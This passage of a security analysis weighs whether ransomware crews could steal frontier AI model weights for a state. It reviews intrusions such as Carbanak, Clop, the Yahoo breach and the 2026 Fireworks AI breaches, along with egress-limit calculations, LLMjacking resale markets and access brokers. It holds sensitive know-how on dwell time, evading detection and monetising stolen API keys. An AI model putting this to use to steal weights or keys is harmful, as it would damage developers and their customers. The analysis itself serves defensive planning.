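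| i-Soon, many targets | Chinese government agencies | Not public | Mainly email | A leak of the company's files, then US charges |

### Bank thieves who watched before they stole

In 2013 a gang began breaking into banks, many of them in Russia and Eastern Europe, with malware that the security company Kaspersky named Carbanak. According to Kaspersky's *Carbanak APT* (2015), the gang had in most cases been in a bank's network for two to four months, and it may have infected hundreds of computers at a single bank.

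The gang needed that time to learn how each bank worked. Its malware logged keystrokes, took a screenshot every 20 seconds and could record video of employees' screens, especially those of system administrators. Once the gang understood the routine, it imitated employees who had permission to move money. It inserted fake transfers after the bank's checks, raised account balances, or made cash machines pay out at set times to waiting accomplices. As far as Kaspersky knew, the gang did not exploit any flaw in the payment systems.

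A thief after model weights would face a similar problem, because an outsider doesn't know a developer's internal rules on who may copy the weights and who has to approve it. Watching administrators for a few months would be a good way to learn them. Carbanak is therefore fairly strong evidence that criminals can do this kind of patient work, at least on networks as well defended as a bank's in 2014. The gang didn't need exceptional technical skill either. Kaspersky's *The Great Bank Robbery*, a shorter account of the same investigation, notes that the gang used no zero-day vulnerabilities and that its main strength was persistence.

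The case is much weaker evidence about moving large files. A bank transfer is a short message, so the gang could steal millions of dollars while sending out very little data. Kaspersky added up the stolen money but not the stolen data. The gang kept its videos at low quality, which saved upload bandwidth, and recorded only while someone was using the computer. Assuming 50 kilobytes per screenshot, an eight-hour day on one computer would produce about 70 megabytes, so a terabyte would take about 14,000 such days.

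The gang also seems to have stopped at about $10 million per bank. Kaspersky suggests that the gang's accomplices may have been unable to move more, or that the gang kept losses within banks' fraud budgets to avoid a full investigation. Someone stealing a model can't avoid attention by taking less.

Kaspersky's estimate that the gang stole up to $1 billion looks like an upper limit. Kaspersky counted up to 100 targets, said at least half of them lost money, and put the losses at $2.5 million to about $10 million per bank. The total reaches $1 billion only if all 100 targets lost $10 million each. If 50 did, the total would be $500 million. Group-IB (2014), another security company that investigated the gang, put the total at about $25 million, most of it stolen in the second half of 2014. Group-IB also found a shorter average time from entry to theft, 42 days. The typical time is therefore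 uncertain, but both companies describe weeks or months of preparation.

Two kinds of evidence exposed the gang. In Ukraine, cash machines dispensed money to people who hadn't touched them. Later, a Russian bank contacted Kaspersky because a system was warning that the bank's domain controller, the server that manages user accounts, was sending data to China. The second discovery is encouraging for AI developers, because a server that holds the weights of an internal model should have just as little reason to contact a foreign address. The same warning would be less useful for a server that answers customers' questions, because it sends data abroad all day.

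After the exposure, the gang disappeared for about five months and then returned with a wider range of targets, according to Kaspersky's *APT-style bank robberies increase with Metel, GCMAN and Carbanak 2.0 attacks* (2016). Police in Spain arrested its alleged leader in 2018. By then the gang had been active for about five years and had broken into more than 100 banks, according to the BBC's *Billion euro cyber-suspect arrested in Spain*.

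Kaspersky's 2016 article also describes a gang it called GCMAN, which waited much longer. The gang broke into a bank's public website about 18 months before anyone discovered the break-in. In that time it probed 70 computers and compromised 56 accounts. About two months before the discovery, someone was trying passwords for an administrator's account on a banking server, but only three times a week, always on Saturdays.

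GCMAN gained nothing from the wait. When its program began sending out $200 a minute, the bank noticed in time to cancel the transfers, which Kaspersky put down to luck. The gang may have been inactive for part of the 18 months, since Kaspersky writes that it "came back" to collect the money. Even so, the case shows that criminals without state backing can keep access to a bank for more than a year.

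### Clop's silence before the extortion email

Clop has to stay quiet for a different reason, which is that it steals from as many organisations as it can before sending any demands. It first obtains a zero-day vulnerability in a product that many organisations use to transfer or store files. Coveware counts five such campaigns. After the Accellion thefts, Clop exploited GoAnywhere and MOVEit in 2023, Cleo in 2024 and Oracle E-Business Suite, a package of business software, in 2025. The Accellion exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, so Clop seems to have bought the hardest part of the work.

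All the victims in a campaign use a product with the same flaw. If one of them discovers the theft early, the vendor can fix the product and warn the rest, and Clop loses most of its potential income. Clop therefore has reason to stay hidden until it has copied the files, but not afterward.

In the Oracle campaign, Mandiant found successful break-ins as early as August 2025, and a group claiming to be Clop sent its extortion emails in September, according to Help Net Security. The first thefts therefore went unnoticed for weeks, but for no more than about two months. Nobody can reliably say how much the group took because most victims lacked the records to work it out, whereas many MOVEit victims could determine for themselves what Clop had accessed.

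Of all these cases, Clop's campaigns are the best evidence that extortionists can copy files from many organisations without setting off alarms. To stay hidden, a group stealing files for a state would only need to skip the extortion email. It would also lose less ransom income by staying silent than it once would have. Coveware estimates that close to 20% of the 100 to 150 GoAnywhere victims paid. The Oracle campaign brought in very little by comparison, even though the stolen data was often sensitive and victims couldn't tell what had been taken.

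But Clop's method isn't well suited to stealing weights. Coveware notes that the whole attack often takes place outside the victim's network, on a product exposed to the internet. File-transfer servers are built to send large files, so a large theft from one may not look unusual, but a developer should never keep frontier weights on such a system. Clop also takes whatever its chosen product contains, and it can fail at most organisations as long as it succeeds at enough of them.

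### Yahoo and the criminals who worked for the FSB

The Yahoo breach is the best-documented case of a state using criminals for a long, quiet theft. In 2017 the US Department of Justice charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two criminal hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov. The indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, alleges that the group entered Yahoo's network in early 2014 and began exploring it. In November and December, Belan stole a backup copy of the user database, which contained names, phone numbers and security details for more than 500 million accounts.

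The group used the copy and one of Yahoo's account-management tools to find people of interest. It then forged the cookies that keep users logged in and used them to open more than 6,500 accounts without a password. The targets included Russian journalists, Russian and US officials, and employees of banks and transport companies.

Belan and the FSB officers both helped keep the Yahoo break-in quiet. Belan carried it out, and the intruders installed software that hid how much access they had. The officers told Belan about the FSB's hacking investigations and how it identified criminal hackers, which would have helped him more in avoiding the police than in avoiding Yahoo's security team. His main reward seems to have been protection. He had escaped to Russia after an arrest in Europe in 2013, and the officers put him to work despite an international request to detain him.

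Belan also used the access to make money for himself. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* describes how he searched users' email for credit card and gift card numbers, redirected some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions, and enabled the theft of contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign. Each scheme gave Yahoo another chance to notice him. Criminals hired to steal weights might also be tempted to profit on the side, since an AI company's network also contains customer data and payment details.

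The intruders kept their access until September 2016, about two and a half years after they entered, but they stayed hidden for only the first ten months or so, while they explored the network. Yahoo's security team learned within days of the December 2014 theft that Russian hackers had copied a large amount of user data, according to the SEC (2018), the US financial markets regulator. Yahoo failed to tell investors, and its successor company paid a $35 million penalty.

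Of the data stolen in these cases, the database is also the most like a set of weights, because it was a single large collection. Assuming 500 bytes per account, 500 million accounts would take up 250 GB, about a quarter of the size of the 1.05 TB model used as an example earlier. The prosecutors say Belan moved at least some of the database to his own computer. The copying took two months at most. At 1 GB a day, copying the full 250 GB would have taken more than eight months.

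But the database was useful even if incomplete, and it lost value once Yahoo's users changed their passwords, because the intruders failed to get into those accounts. The FSB therefore had good reason to want the theft kept secret for as long as it used the data. Stolen weights, by contrast, would keep working after the theft was discovered.

Most of this account rests on allegations that no court has tested, and Russia denied any official involvement. The part about Baratov has more support. He lived in Canada and had broken into accounts at Google and other companies, and the FSB officer who handled him paid a bounty for each success. Canadian police arrested him in March 2017, and he pleaded guilty that November, according to the US Department of Justice. His plea describes a request from one of the FSB officers, so a hired criminal whom police could reach did expose his client.

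### EvilCorp's work for Russian intelligence

EvilCorp is the closest match to the crews considered here because it ran ransomware and took orders from intelligence services. The National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024) states that before 2019 Russian intelligence services tasked the gang with cyber attacks and espionage against NATO allies. EvilCorp began deploying ransomware in mid-2017, so it may have done both kinds of work at the same time.

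The EvilCorp case is also the least detailed. The National Crime Agency doesn't name the targets or say what the gang took, how long it stayed or whether anyone noticed. The Star's *Russian ransomware gang worked with Kremlin spies, UK says* (2024) cites a US claim from 2019 that the gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets, had acquired confidential documents for the Russian state. The case is good evidence that a state will give espionage work to a ransomware crew, but not that the crew did the work quietly.

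The arrangement depended heavily on personal connections. Yakubets was the gang's main contact with Russian officials, and his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, was a former senior FSB officer who introduced the gang to others. According to the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), when the United States imposed sanctions and brought charges in December 2019, Benderskiy provided security for senior members and made sure the Russian authorities left them alone. The agency considers this relationship far closer than the usual one between criminals and the Russian state. Without such connections, a crew and a government might find it harder to trust each other, including on promises of protection.

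EvilCorp's reaction to the sanctions shows how quickly a crew can change its habits. They made it harder for the gang to get victims to pay. By mid-2020 it had stopped using Dridex, its best-known malware, and was deploying new ransomware called WastedLocker. It later released four more kinds of ransomware under different names, and some members used LockBit's. Members also abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements.

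They made these changes to hide who they were, but they still had to tell each victim about the attack to get paid. Such a disguise would help a state client deny involvement, but it would not help keep the transfer undetected. One of the renamed products, Phoenix Locker, brought in a $40 million ransom, the largest on record at the time, so the gang could evidently disguise itself without giving up extortion.

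### A contractor and a moonlighting spy

i-Soon was a commercial contractor, a Chinese company whose staff hacked for government agencies, so its record says little about what ransomware crews could do. It does show what a state pays for stolen data. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the charges, the company asked for roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It sometimes worked on request and sometimes stole data first and looked for a buyer afterwards.

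The $100 million that Banerjee suggests for a set of weights would buy more than 1,300 inboxes at $75,000 each. A contractor paid per inbox can also move on from a difficult target, unlike a crew hired to steal one set of weights. i-Soon also failed to keep its clients' secrets when a large collection of its internal files appeared online in February 2024.

North Korea's hackers also need separate treatment. They often steal money, as criminals do, but they work for their government and have its support, so their long, patient thefts are evidence of what a state service can do.

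Some individuals seem to take part in both espionage and crime. In February 2025 the security company Symantec described a ransomware attack on a South Asian software company in which the intruder used tools that Symantec associated with Chinese espionage. Symantec thought the intruder was most likely a member of an espionage group using their employer's tools to earn money on the side. SentinelLABS mentions that extortion in such cases could also be cover for a state operation.

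If Symantec is right, someone with the means to work quietly chose to reveal themselves for a ransom. That would support the idea that how long intruders stay hidden depends more on motive than on skill. But this is a single case, and the same person may not have done both jobs, because groups can share or steal each other's tools.

### Why they stayed quiet

How long these intruders stayed hidden depended mostly on where their money came from, and none stayed hidden longer than their income or client required. The Carbanak gang couldn't steal from a bank until it understood the bank's routines. Clop would have lost most of its victims if the first one had raised the alarm. The FSB wanted to keep reading people's email, so Belan had to keep his access.

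The pattern may also arise because patient people choose crimes that require patience, in which case paying an impatient crew would not make it patient. Comparing different gangs can't settle this, so it is more useful to look at people who changed their behaviour. Belan already had a record of breaking into online shops when the FSB put him to work, and he then took part in an intrusion that lasted more than two years. Clop ran a ransomware business before it learned to steal from hundreds of organisations without alerting them. Both cases suggest that criminals can adapt to a new kind of reward, although Belan and Clop were unusually capable to begin with.

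Whatever their motive, however, the intruders in three of these cases hid well while they explored the network and were much easier to notice when something left it. GCMAN spent 18 months in a bank unnoticed and failed when it started to move money. Yahoo's security team learned of the database theft within days. One bank that Carbanak attacked noticed data leaving for China. Clop is the main exception, and it took its data from products that many organisations watch less closely than their own servers.

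This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to steal weights, because the transfer is the largest part of the job. Even if a state paid a crew to wait, the crew would still have to transfer a terabyte of data.

### What an egress limit would have changed

No public evidence suggests that any of these targets strictly capped outgoing data. The table shows how much of a model each group could have taken in the time it actually stayed if outgoing data had been capped at 1 GB a day. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a useful copy might be only a tenth of the full size.

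| Case | Approximate stay | Share of a 1.05 TB copy | Share of a copy a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbanak, Group-IB's average | 42 days | 4% | 40% |
| Clop's Oracle campaign, longest possible | 60 days | 6% | 57% |
| Carbanak, upper end of Kaspersky's range | 4 months | 12% | All of it |
| Yahoo, until the database theft | 10 months | 29% | All of it |
| GCMAN | 18 months | 52% | All of it |
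| Yahoo, until the intruders lost access | 30 months | 87% | All of it |

These figures are a best case for the thieves, since they assume that copying starts on the first day and uses the whole allowance. The intruders at Yahoo needed most of a year before they took the database. Even so, no group stayed long enough for a full copy. The smaller copy is more worrying, because the stays at Yahoo and GCMAN's bank and the longest of the Carbanak thefts would have been long enough to take it. With a cap of 0.1 GB a day, none of the groups would have finished even the smaller copy.

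A slow transfer might also be harder to notice than the ones that exposed Carbanak and Belan. But the thief would have to repeat the riskiest part of the operation hundreds of times, and none of these groups is known to have steadily transferred bulk data for that long.

It's hard to tell how typical these groups are. As with Mandiant's figures, the intruders who hid best are missing from the record. Gangs that a bank's security team removed in the first week are mostly missing too, because people rarely write long reports about them. The cases show that some criminals can stay hidden for months, but they are weak evidence of how many could, or how likely a particular crew would be to succeed.

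What was stolen in these cases also differs from model weights. Where the public record shows what a state received, it was mostly email, personal records and access to accounts. An intelligence service can use one inbox without having the others, and Belan's copy of the database would have been valuable even with millions of accounts missing. None of these states is known to have asked criminals for a single huge file that would be worthless unless it was complete.

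## What criminals have taken from AI companies so far

Intruders have taken code, customer records and access keys from AI companies and their suppliers, and in one case reached unfinished models. None of the cases below is a confirmed theft of a finished, closed frontier model.

The public record may have gaps, because companies don't always announce break-ins. According to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*, a private individual hacked into an online forum for OpenAI employees in 2023 and saw internal secrets. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times.

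AI companies' suppliers have been a weak point for years. In 2024 researchers from the security company Wiz described breaking into three services that host AI models: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They reached other customers' private models and data and reported the flaws, which the companies fixed, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). All three services separated customers with software barriers called containers, which Wiz concluded were too weak on their own. In November 2025, OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) disclosed a breach at an analytics firm that affected users of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

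### Mistral's code and the ENCFORGE ransomware

In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered about 5 GB of Mistral's code for $25,000. The same campaign reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* links the group to attacks on developer tools that companies trust. In these supply-chain attacks, criminals tamper with software that many companies install and collect passwords and keys from each of them. The article also mentions recent TeamPCP arrests.

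Criminals can get into an AI company this way without having targeted it. The harm can also continue long after the victim removes the software. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*, which covers the first half of 2026, reports that other groups used credentials from such attacks months after the original theft.

TeamPCP's asking price was about a sixth of the median ransom payment that Zscaler and TRM Labs found, and one four-thousandth of the $100 million that Banerjee suggests for a set of frontier weights. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its best models, so a state has less need for stolen code to run them. Code from a developer that kept all its weights secret might sell for more.

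Limits on outbound data that are designed to protect model weights would do little to protect code. At 290 Mbit/s, the rate that moves a terabyte overnight, 5 GB of code takes just over two minutes to transfer. Even with a cap of 1 GB a day, the transfer takes only five days.

Two months later, in July 2026, the ENCFORGE ransomware encrypted model files but copied nothing out, according to the cloud-security company Sysdig. Its operator, known as JADEPUFFER, was evidently counting on the owner to pay to get the models back, and so did not need to find another buyer.

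An attacker normally has to read a file to encrypt it, so JADEPUFFER probably had much of the access a thief would need and would only have had to transfer the files out. An egress limit doesn't protect against encryption, because the files never leave. The victim needs a backup the attacker can't reach, although each backup is another copy to guard against theft.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

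In the most relevant case so far, intruders broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. Fireworks is an inference provider, a company that runs AI models for other companies and so holds copies of their weights. It had more than 10,000 customers and a valuation of $17.5 billion. In its July funding announcement, Fireworks (2026) named Uber and Shopify among the companies that train and run custom models on its platform, and said businesses were increasingly building these on open models.

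| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone has used its internal credentials to reach secrets stored with customers' evaluation jobs |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and reports no evidence of access to models, training data or queries |
| 23 October | A cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research and development machines has a security breach |
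| 24 October | Intruders use that company to reach the machines and run a program of their own, exposing more customer data; Fireworks detects them the same day |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an updated notice with a longer list of affected data, including some models |

The sequence of events comes from Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*; Infobae (2026), *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial*; and Yang (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. "Secrets" here means passwords and keys that let people or programs into other systems.

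In its updated notice, Fireworks said the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg article. Yang describes the "incomplete models" as the unfinished weights of a few customers. The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia lists model weights without saying they were unfinished, which makes the loss sound more serious than the quoted wording supports.

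"Incomplete models" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training, as Yang reads it, or partial copies of finished models. A state client would have little use for either. If these were custom versions of open models, like much of what Fireworks hosts, anyone could already download the base model, and only the changes from the customer's own training would be secret. Developers can store those changes in a small add-on file instead of a full set of weights, so the thieves may not have needed to move anything close to a terabyte.

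The case is still the closest on record to a ransomware crew stealing model weights for a state, because criminals came within reach of private weights at a company whose business is holding them. It is also a reason to distrust early reports. On 9 October, Fireworks had found no sign of access to models, but it changed its conclusion a month later, after hiring Unit 42 to investigate. A developer that discovers an intruder might be similarly slow to learn whether its weights were stolen.

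Greig reports that Fireworks' notice attributes the attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. But according to Claims Journal, the evidence links the group to the first breach, and Fireworks did not name anyone for the second. Yang assumes the same group carried out both, which may well be true but is not established.

Fireworks thinks the attackers may have wanted to steal access tokens, which are digital keys to online services, and resell them, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If Fireworks is right, the thieves probably came across the unfinished models while looking for tokens.

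In the second breach, Fireworks detected the intruders on the day they reached its machines, far faster than the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations, but customers still lost data. The breach involved tens of thousands of files, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Claims Journal. Yang reports that Fireworks saw no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October, so its response seems to have worked, but only after the theft.

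Same-day detection could also be too slow to stop the theft of a complete model, since a terabyte takes just over 13 minutes to copy at 10 Gbit/s.

### What Cursor, Uber and Notion lost

Fireworks' customers lost more than data. Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies shared. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what an attacker did with it:

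1. The attacker copied records of users' coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed.
2. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's internal tools, which held old code, support data and more credentials.
3. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's online marketplace. The copy tried to give the attacker a lasting way into each user's computer.

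The tampered extension stayed up for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November. Cursor says the attack did not affect its app, main production systems or customers' code.

The key gave read-only access, but the attacker found more powerful credentials in the files. A frontier developer could face the same problem with a supplier that holds no weights, if the supplier's data includes credentials that employees pasted into a chat or support ticket. The developer's network would then have to stop anyone using those credentials from reaching the weights, which is the purpose of the separation RAND recommends.

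Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves took personal data such as their names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers, according to Inc. Russia. Such records are much more useful to an extortion crew than to a state that wants an AI model.

Notion, which makes workplace software, lost transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI assistant. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of workspaces and that most did not identify the customer. Notion had used Fireworks to run open models and to sort conversations by topic for a feature that shows companies how they use AI. The transcripts contained whatever people had typed, which could include passwords.

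Notion's experience also shows how long it can take to measure a loss. Fireworks contacted Notion on 2 November, nine days after detecting the second breach, and the first assessment was that only artificial test data was involved. Notion cut its connection the next morning. Fireworks warned of a possible leak of real records on 6 November, and the companies had a final list on 8 November, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

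### Black October

Fireworks was one of many victims that month. Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine services for AI developers that had disclosed incidents in October in their analysis for Wiz, *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*. Infobae reports that Wiz's count later rose to 14 with cases from the first days of November. Commentators were also calling the month Black October, according to Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet*.

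The attackers got in by different routes. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Railway suspected a weakness in the system that builds its software, Warp pointed to a supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system. But according to Read and McCarthy, all the public reports describe attackers searching for environment variables, the settings in which programs often store passwords and keys, and particularly for keys to AI models.

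Wiz found no single flaw behind the attacks and too little evidence to blame one group for all of them. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs that a swarm of AI agents had taken part. The attackers could be one group or separate groups that saw the same opportunity.

Some intruders stayed longer than those in Fireworks' second breach. Read and McCarthy date the incident at Brev, a service owned by Nvidia, to 4–20 October. Those 16 days are close to Mandiant's median for all intrusions. Northflank warned its customers after an alert from Wiz, an outside company, and asked them to assume that thieves had every stored credential. Zeabur decided to close because of its breach.

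In sixteen days, an intruder could copy only 16 GB under a cap of 1 GB a day, far less than a terabyte. At 500 GB a day, which a busy public service might send out, the intruder could copy 8 terabytes, enough for more than seven copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4. These platforms mostly host other companies' programs and keys, so the calculation applies to them only where they also hold weights. It applies directly to an inference provider with a similar delay.

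### How criminals make money from stolen AI access

LLMjacking is using or reselling someone else's paid access to an AI model. Sysdig traces the term to May 2024 and describes an underground market that has grown since. The thief needs only a working key, a short piece of text that a program sends with each request. The AI company runs the model as usual and bills the key's owner.

A stolen API key lets a thief send prompts and read answers, as the paying customer could, but it does not give access to the model's weights. The thousands of stolen keys in circulation are therefore not evidence that anyone has come close to stealing weights.

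Wiz followed two corporate keys that thieves had taken from one of the October victims. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request, during a one-minute sweep that tried keys from several organisations. The thieves then made 14 to 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked. After four days, according to Read and McCarthy, use of the first key jumped to about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and roughly 90% of them succeeded. Most went to Anthropic's Opus models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

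Seven days after the theft, the second key turned up in what looked like a resale operation. One address sent about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Infobae puts the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices. The thieves waited a few days before using the keys heavily, but this was much easier than the waiting a slow theft of weights would require, because they only had to avoid using up a key too early.

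Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on several thefts of AI access that Mandiant investigated during the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of these incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which a thief supplying a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

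The number of requests is a poor guide to the damage. Jet Night's supplier cost its victim almost $2 per request, while use of the two keys that Wiz followed cost about 6 cents per successful request. A request can contain a single sentence or hundreds of pages, and some models cost far more than others.

Criminals also earn less than their victims lose. A marketplace called silver.inc sold access at 40–60% below the normal price, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. At that discount, $100,000 of stolen use would bring in $40,000 to $60,000. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use, so it would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in the $1 million that one victim lost in a day. CrowdStrike, another security company, describes "cost harvesting", in which some attackers resell nothing and run up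 the bill just to hurt the victim.

The trade in stolen AI access already has specialists, much like ransomware. Google found that some groups break in and others, which it calls LLM Mixers, pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case, taken from a CrowdStrike report, in which a hijacked account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers, who must have been ready to use the account as soon as it worked.

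Defenders can limit the damage by giving each key as few permissions as possible, setting a spending limit on it and replacing it regularly. Fireworks also warned customers that deleting a key from a hosting platform does not cancel it. The owner has to revoke the key through the company that issued it.

### Why stolen access pays sooner than weights

A crew that breaks into an AI company can look for keys or model weights, and keys are easier to turn into money in almost every way.

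| | Access keys | Weights for a state client |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data to move | A line of text | Probably hundreds of gigabytes or more |
| First income | Within days | After the client has a working copy |
| Buyers | Many small customers | One government, or a few |
| Computing power | The victim pays for it | The client has to supply it |
| If the victim notices | The crew loses one key and uses another | The crew may lose the whole job |

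The two keys that Wiz followed give a rough idea of the income. At half the list price, $100,000 of use would bring in $50,000, or $25,000 per key, within about a week of the theft. This is an upper estimate of the thief's share, since a reseller would keep part of it. TeamPCP also asked $25,000 for Mistral's code.

In the earlier pricing example, a crew that tried to steal the weights had a 20% chance of earning $20 million, or $4 million on average. To earn $4 million from stolen keys, it would have to steal and use up 160 such keys. That is a lot for a small group, but one break-in at a hosting platform can expose many customers' keys at once. The income would also be steady, whereas four out of five crews that tried for the weights would work for months and earn nothing.

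Stolen access therefore pays sooner and more reliably than weights, though not necessarily more. A wealthy crew could afford to gamble on the $20 million, but for most others keys are the obvious choice. Google expects criminals to start favouring LLMjacking over secretly mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Having this option makes crews less likely to go after weights on their own initiative and raises the price a state would have to offer.

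Stolen access may already be going to some of the same customers who would want stolen weights. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed their breaches on attempts at distillation, and Read and McCarthy think distillation adds to the demand for stolen keys. Someone who copies a model using stolen keys avoids both the bill and the need to open fraudulent accounts. But Wiz did not establish that any Chinese AI company was behind the October attacks, so the link to a state's interests remains speculative.

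The two keys also provided too little access for a large distillation campaign. They produced roughly 1.7 million successful requests, about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July 2026. A large campaign would need a regular supply of new keys. If criminals could provide that supply, distillation would become cheaper. This would raise the value of the client's best alternative (A in the pricing formula) and lower what the client should pay for weights.

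A stolen key can't replace a private copy, because the developer can still monitor the key's use and cut it off. The key also gives access only to models the developer sells, which excludes unreleased ones. The thieves in Wiz's first case could use Opus 5.5 but not Claude Fable 5.1.

### Suppliers' copies and a developer's own enclosure

These cases are fairly strong evidence that criminals can break into companies that hold other people's models. Wiz's researchers had reached private models at three hosts by 2024, and in 2026 a criminal group reached some customers' unfinished models at Fireworks. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a complete frontier model in place of those files would have been better protected.

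Whether frontier weights are exposed in this way depends on who holds copies. Fireworks specialises in open models, but closed models also run outside their developers' buildings, as the requests to Anthropic's models through Amazon's service show. A very large cloud company may protect them much better than a start-up founded in 2022. A developer can check by asking each supplier how it isolates the weights, how much data can leave, and who else has access to the machines. The last question matters because the second group of intruders reached Fireworks through its own supplier.

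The cases are much weaker evidence about the systems where a frontier developer keeps its weights. TeamPCP's campaign reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the hacker in 2023 reached a staff forum. If a developer follows RAND's recommendations for SL3, neither kind of access would be enough to read the weights, because they sit on separate machines that few employees can use. No public account describes criminals getting into machines like these and trying to copy a model, successfully or not.

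The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak evidence that developers' defences work, because crews do not appear to have tried hard to steal them. In the cases where the thieves' aims are reasonably clear, they wanted keys, ransoms or something small enough to sell quickly.

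## Whether a crew could buy or borrow the skills it lacks

A crew hired to steal a frontier model would have to reach a few isolated machines, pick out the right files and keep a transfer going for months under a tight egress limit. Most crews have little practice at any of this. But they already buy much of what they use from other criminals, and a state client could contribute its own skills.

### Selling only the entry

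In the simplest arrangement, the crew breaks into the developer's network and hands over the access, and the state's own hackers do the slow work of finding and copying the weights. Criminals already trade access this way, sometimes passing it on within 22 seconds of getting it. The crew gets its money early and doesn't have to stay hidden in the network for months, which is probably the part of the job it would do worst.

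*#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory from the US agencies CISA, FBI and HHS, updated in August 2026, describes what the Medusa ransomware group offers initial access brokers. Medusa, which had attacked more than 500 victims by April 2026, offers them between $100 and $1 million and the chance to work for it exclusively, though most brokers seem willing to serve several groups. Roman Sannikov of the firm iCounter told SC Media that the range reflects two tiers: cheap access bought on the open market, and well-paid brokers whom Medusa keeps close. This is his interpretation, as the advisory doesn't describe such tiers. If he is right, some brokers already seek access for a single customer, as a state would need them to.

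A state could easily outbid Medusa. Suppose, as in the earlier pricing example, that a working copy is worth $40 million more to the client than its best alternative, and that exposure would cost the client $20 million. The theft has a 20% chance of success and a 20% chance of exposing the client. An entry is then worth at most

0.2 × $40 million − 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million

before the cost of the state's own hackers. That is four times Medusa's highest price. It is also what the crew would earn on average by attempting the whole theft, except that the crew would get it for certain and at the start. The client would pay less if its own hackers could get in more cheaply, and a capable state's hackers probably could.

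There is some precedent for spies using criminals' access. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that Secret Blizzard, a hacking group that the US government links to the FSB, had reached Ukrainian military devices through a criminal malware network called Amadey. Microsoft could not tell whether the group had bought the access or stolen it.

Access bought from a broker usually leads to an ordinary laptop or server. A developer that follows RAND's advice for SL3 keeps the weights on separate machines, so the state's hackers would still have to do most of the difficult work. Brokers also tend to sell whatever access they already have. Medusa itself goes after victims with unpatched software and doesn't focus on particular organisations, so a client that wants access to one AI company might wait a long time for a suitable offer. Access to a supplier that holds a copy of the weights may be easier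 to find for sale.

The first intruder may also have set off security alerts. If the security team investigates them and cleans the infected machine a week later, the state loses its access too. Spies who broke in themselves could have chosen a method less likely to be detected.

Resale is probably the bigger danger. If the broker sells the same access to a ransomware crew, that crew will announce itself within days or weeks, and the victim will hire investigators to search the whole network. They may find the state's hackers too. The client can pay extra for exclusive access but can't check that the broker hasn't resold it. Even an honest broker can't keep others out if the broker got in through a widely known flaw. According to the advisory, Medusa starts using newly announced exploits within 24 hours, and other crews can do the same.

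### Recruiting an insider

Criminals sometimes offer employees money for access. In 2020, according to the US Department of Justice, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered an employee $1 million to plant malware on his company's network. Elon Musk later identified the company as Tesla. Kriuchkov's partners planned to steal data and extort the company, but the employee reported the offer, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021. In 2025 the BBC reporter Joe Tidy wrote that someone claiming to represent the ransomware group Medusa had offered him 15% of any ransom, and later 25%, for access to his work laptop. Tidy told the BBC's security team.

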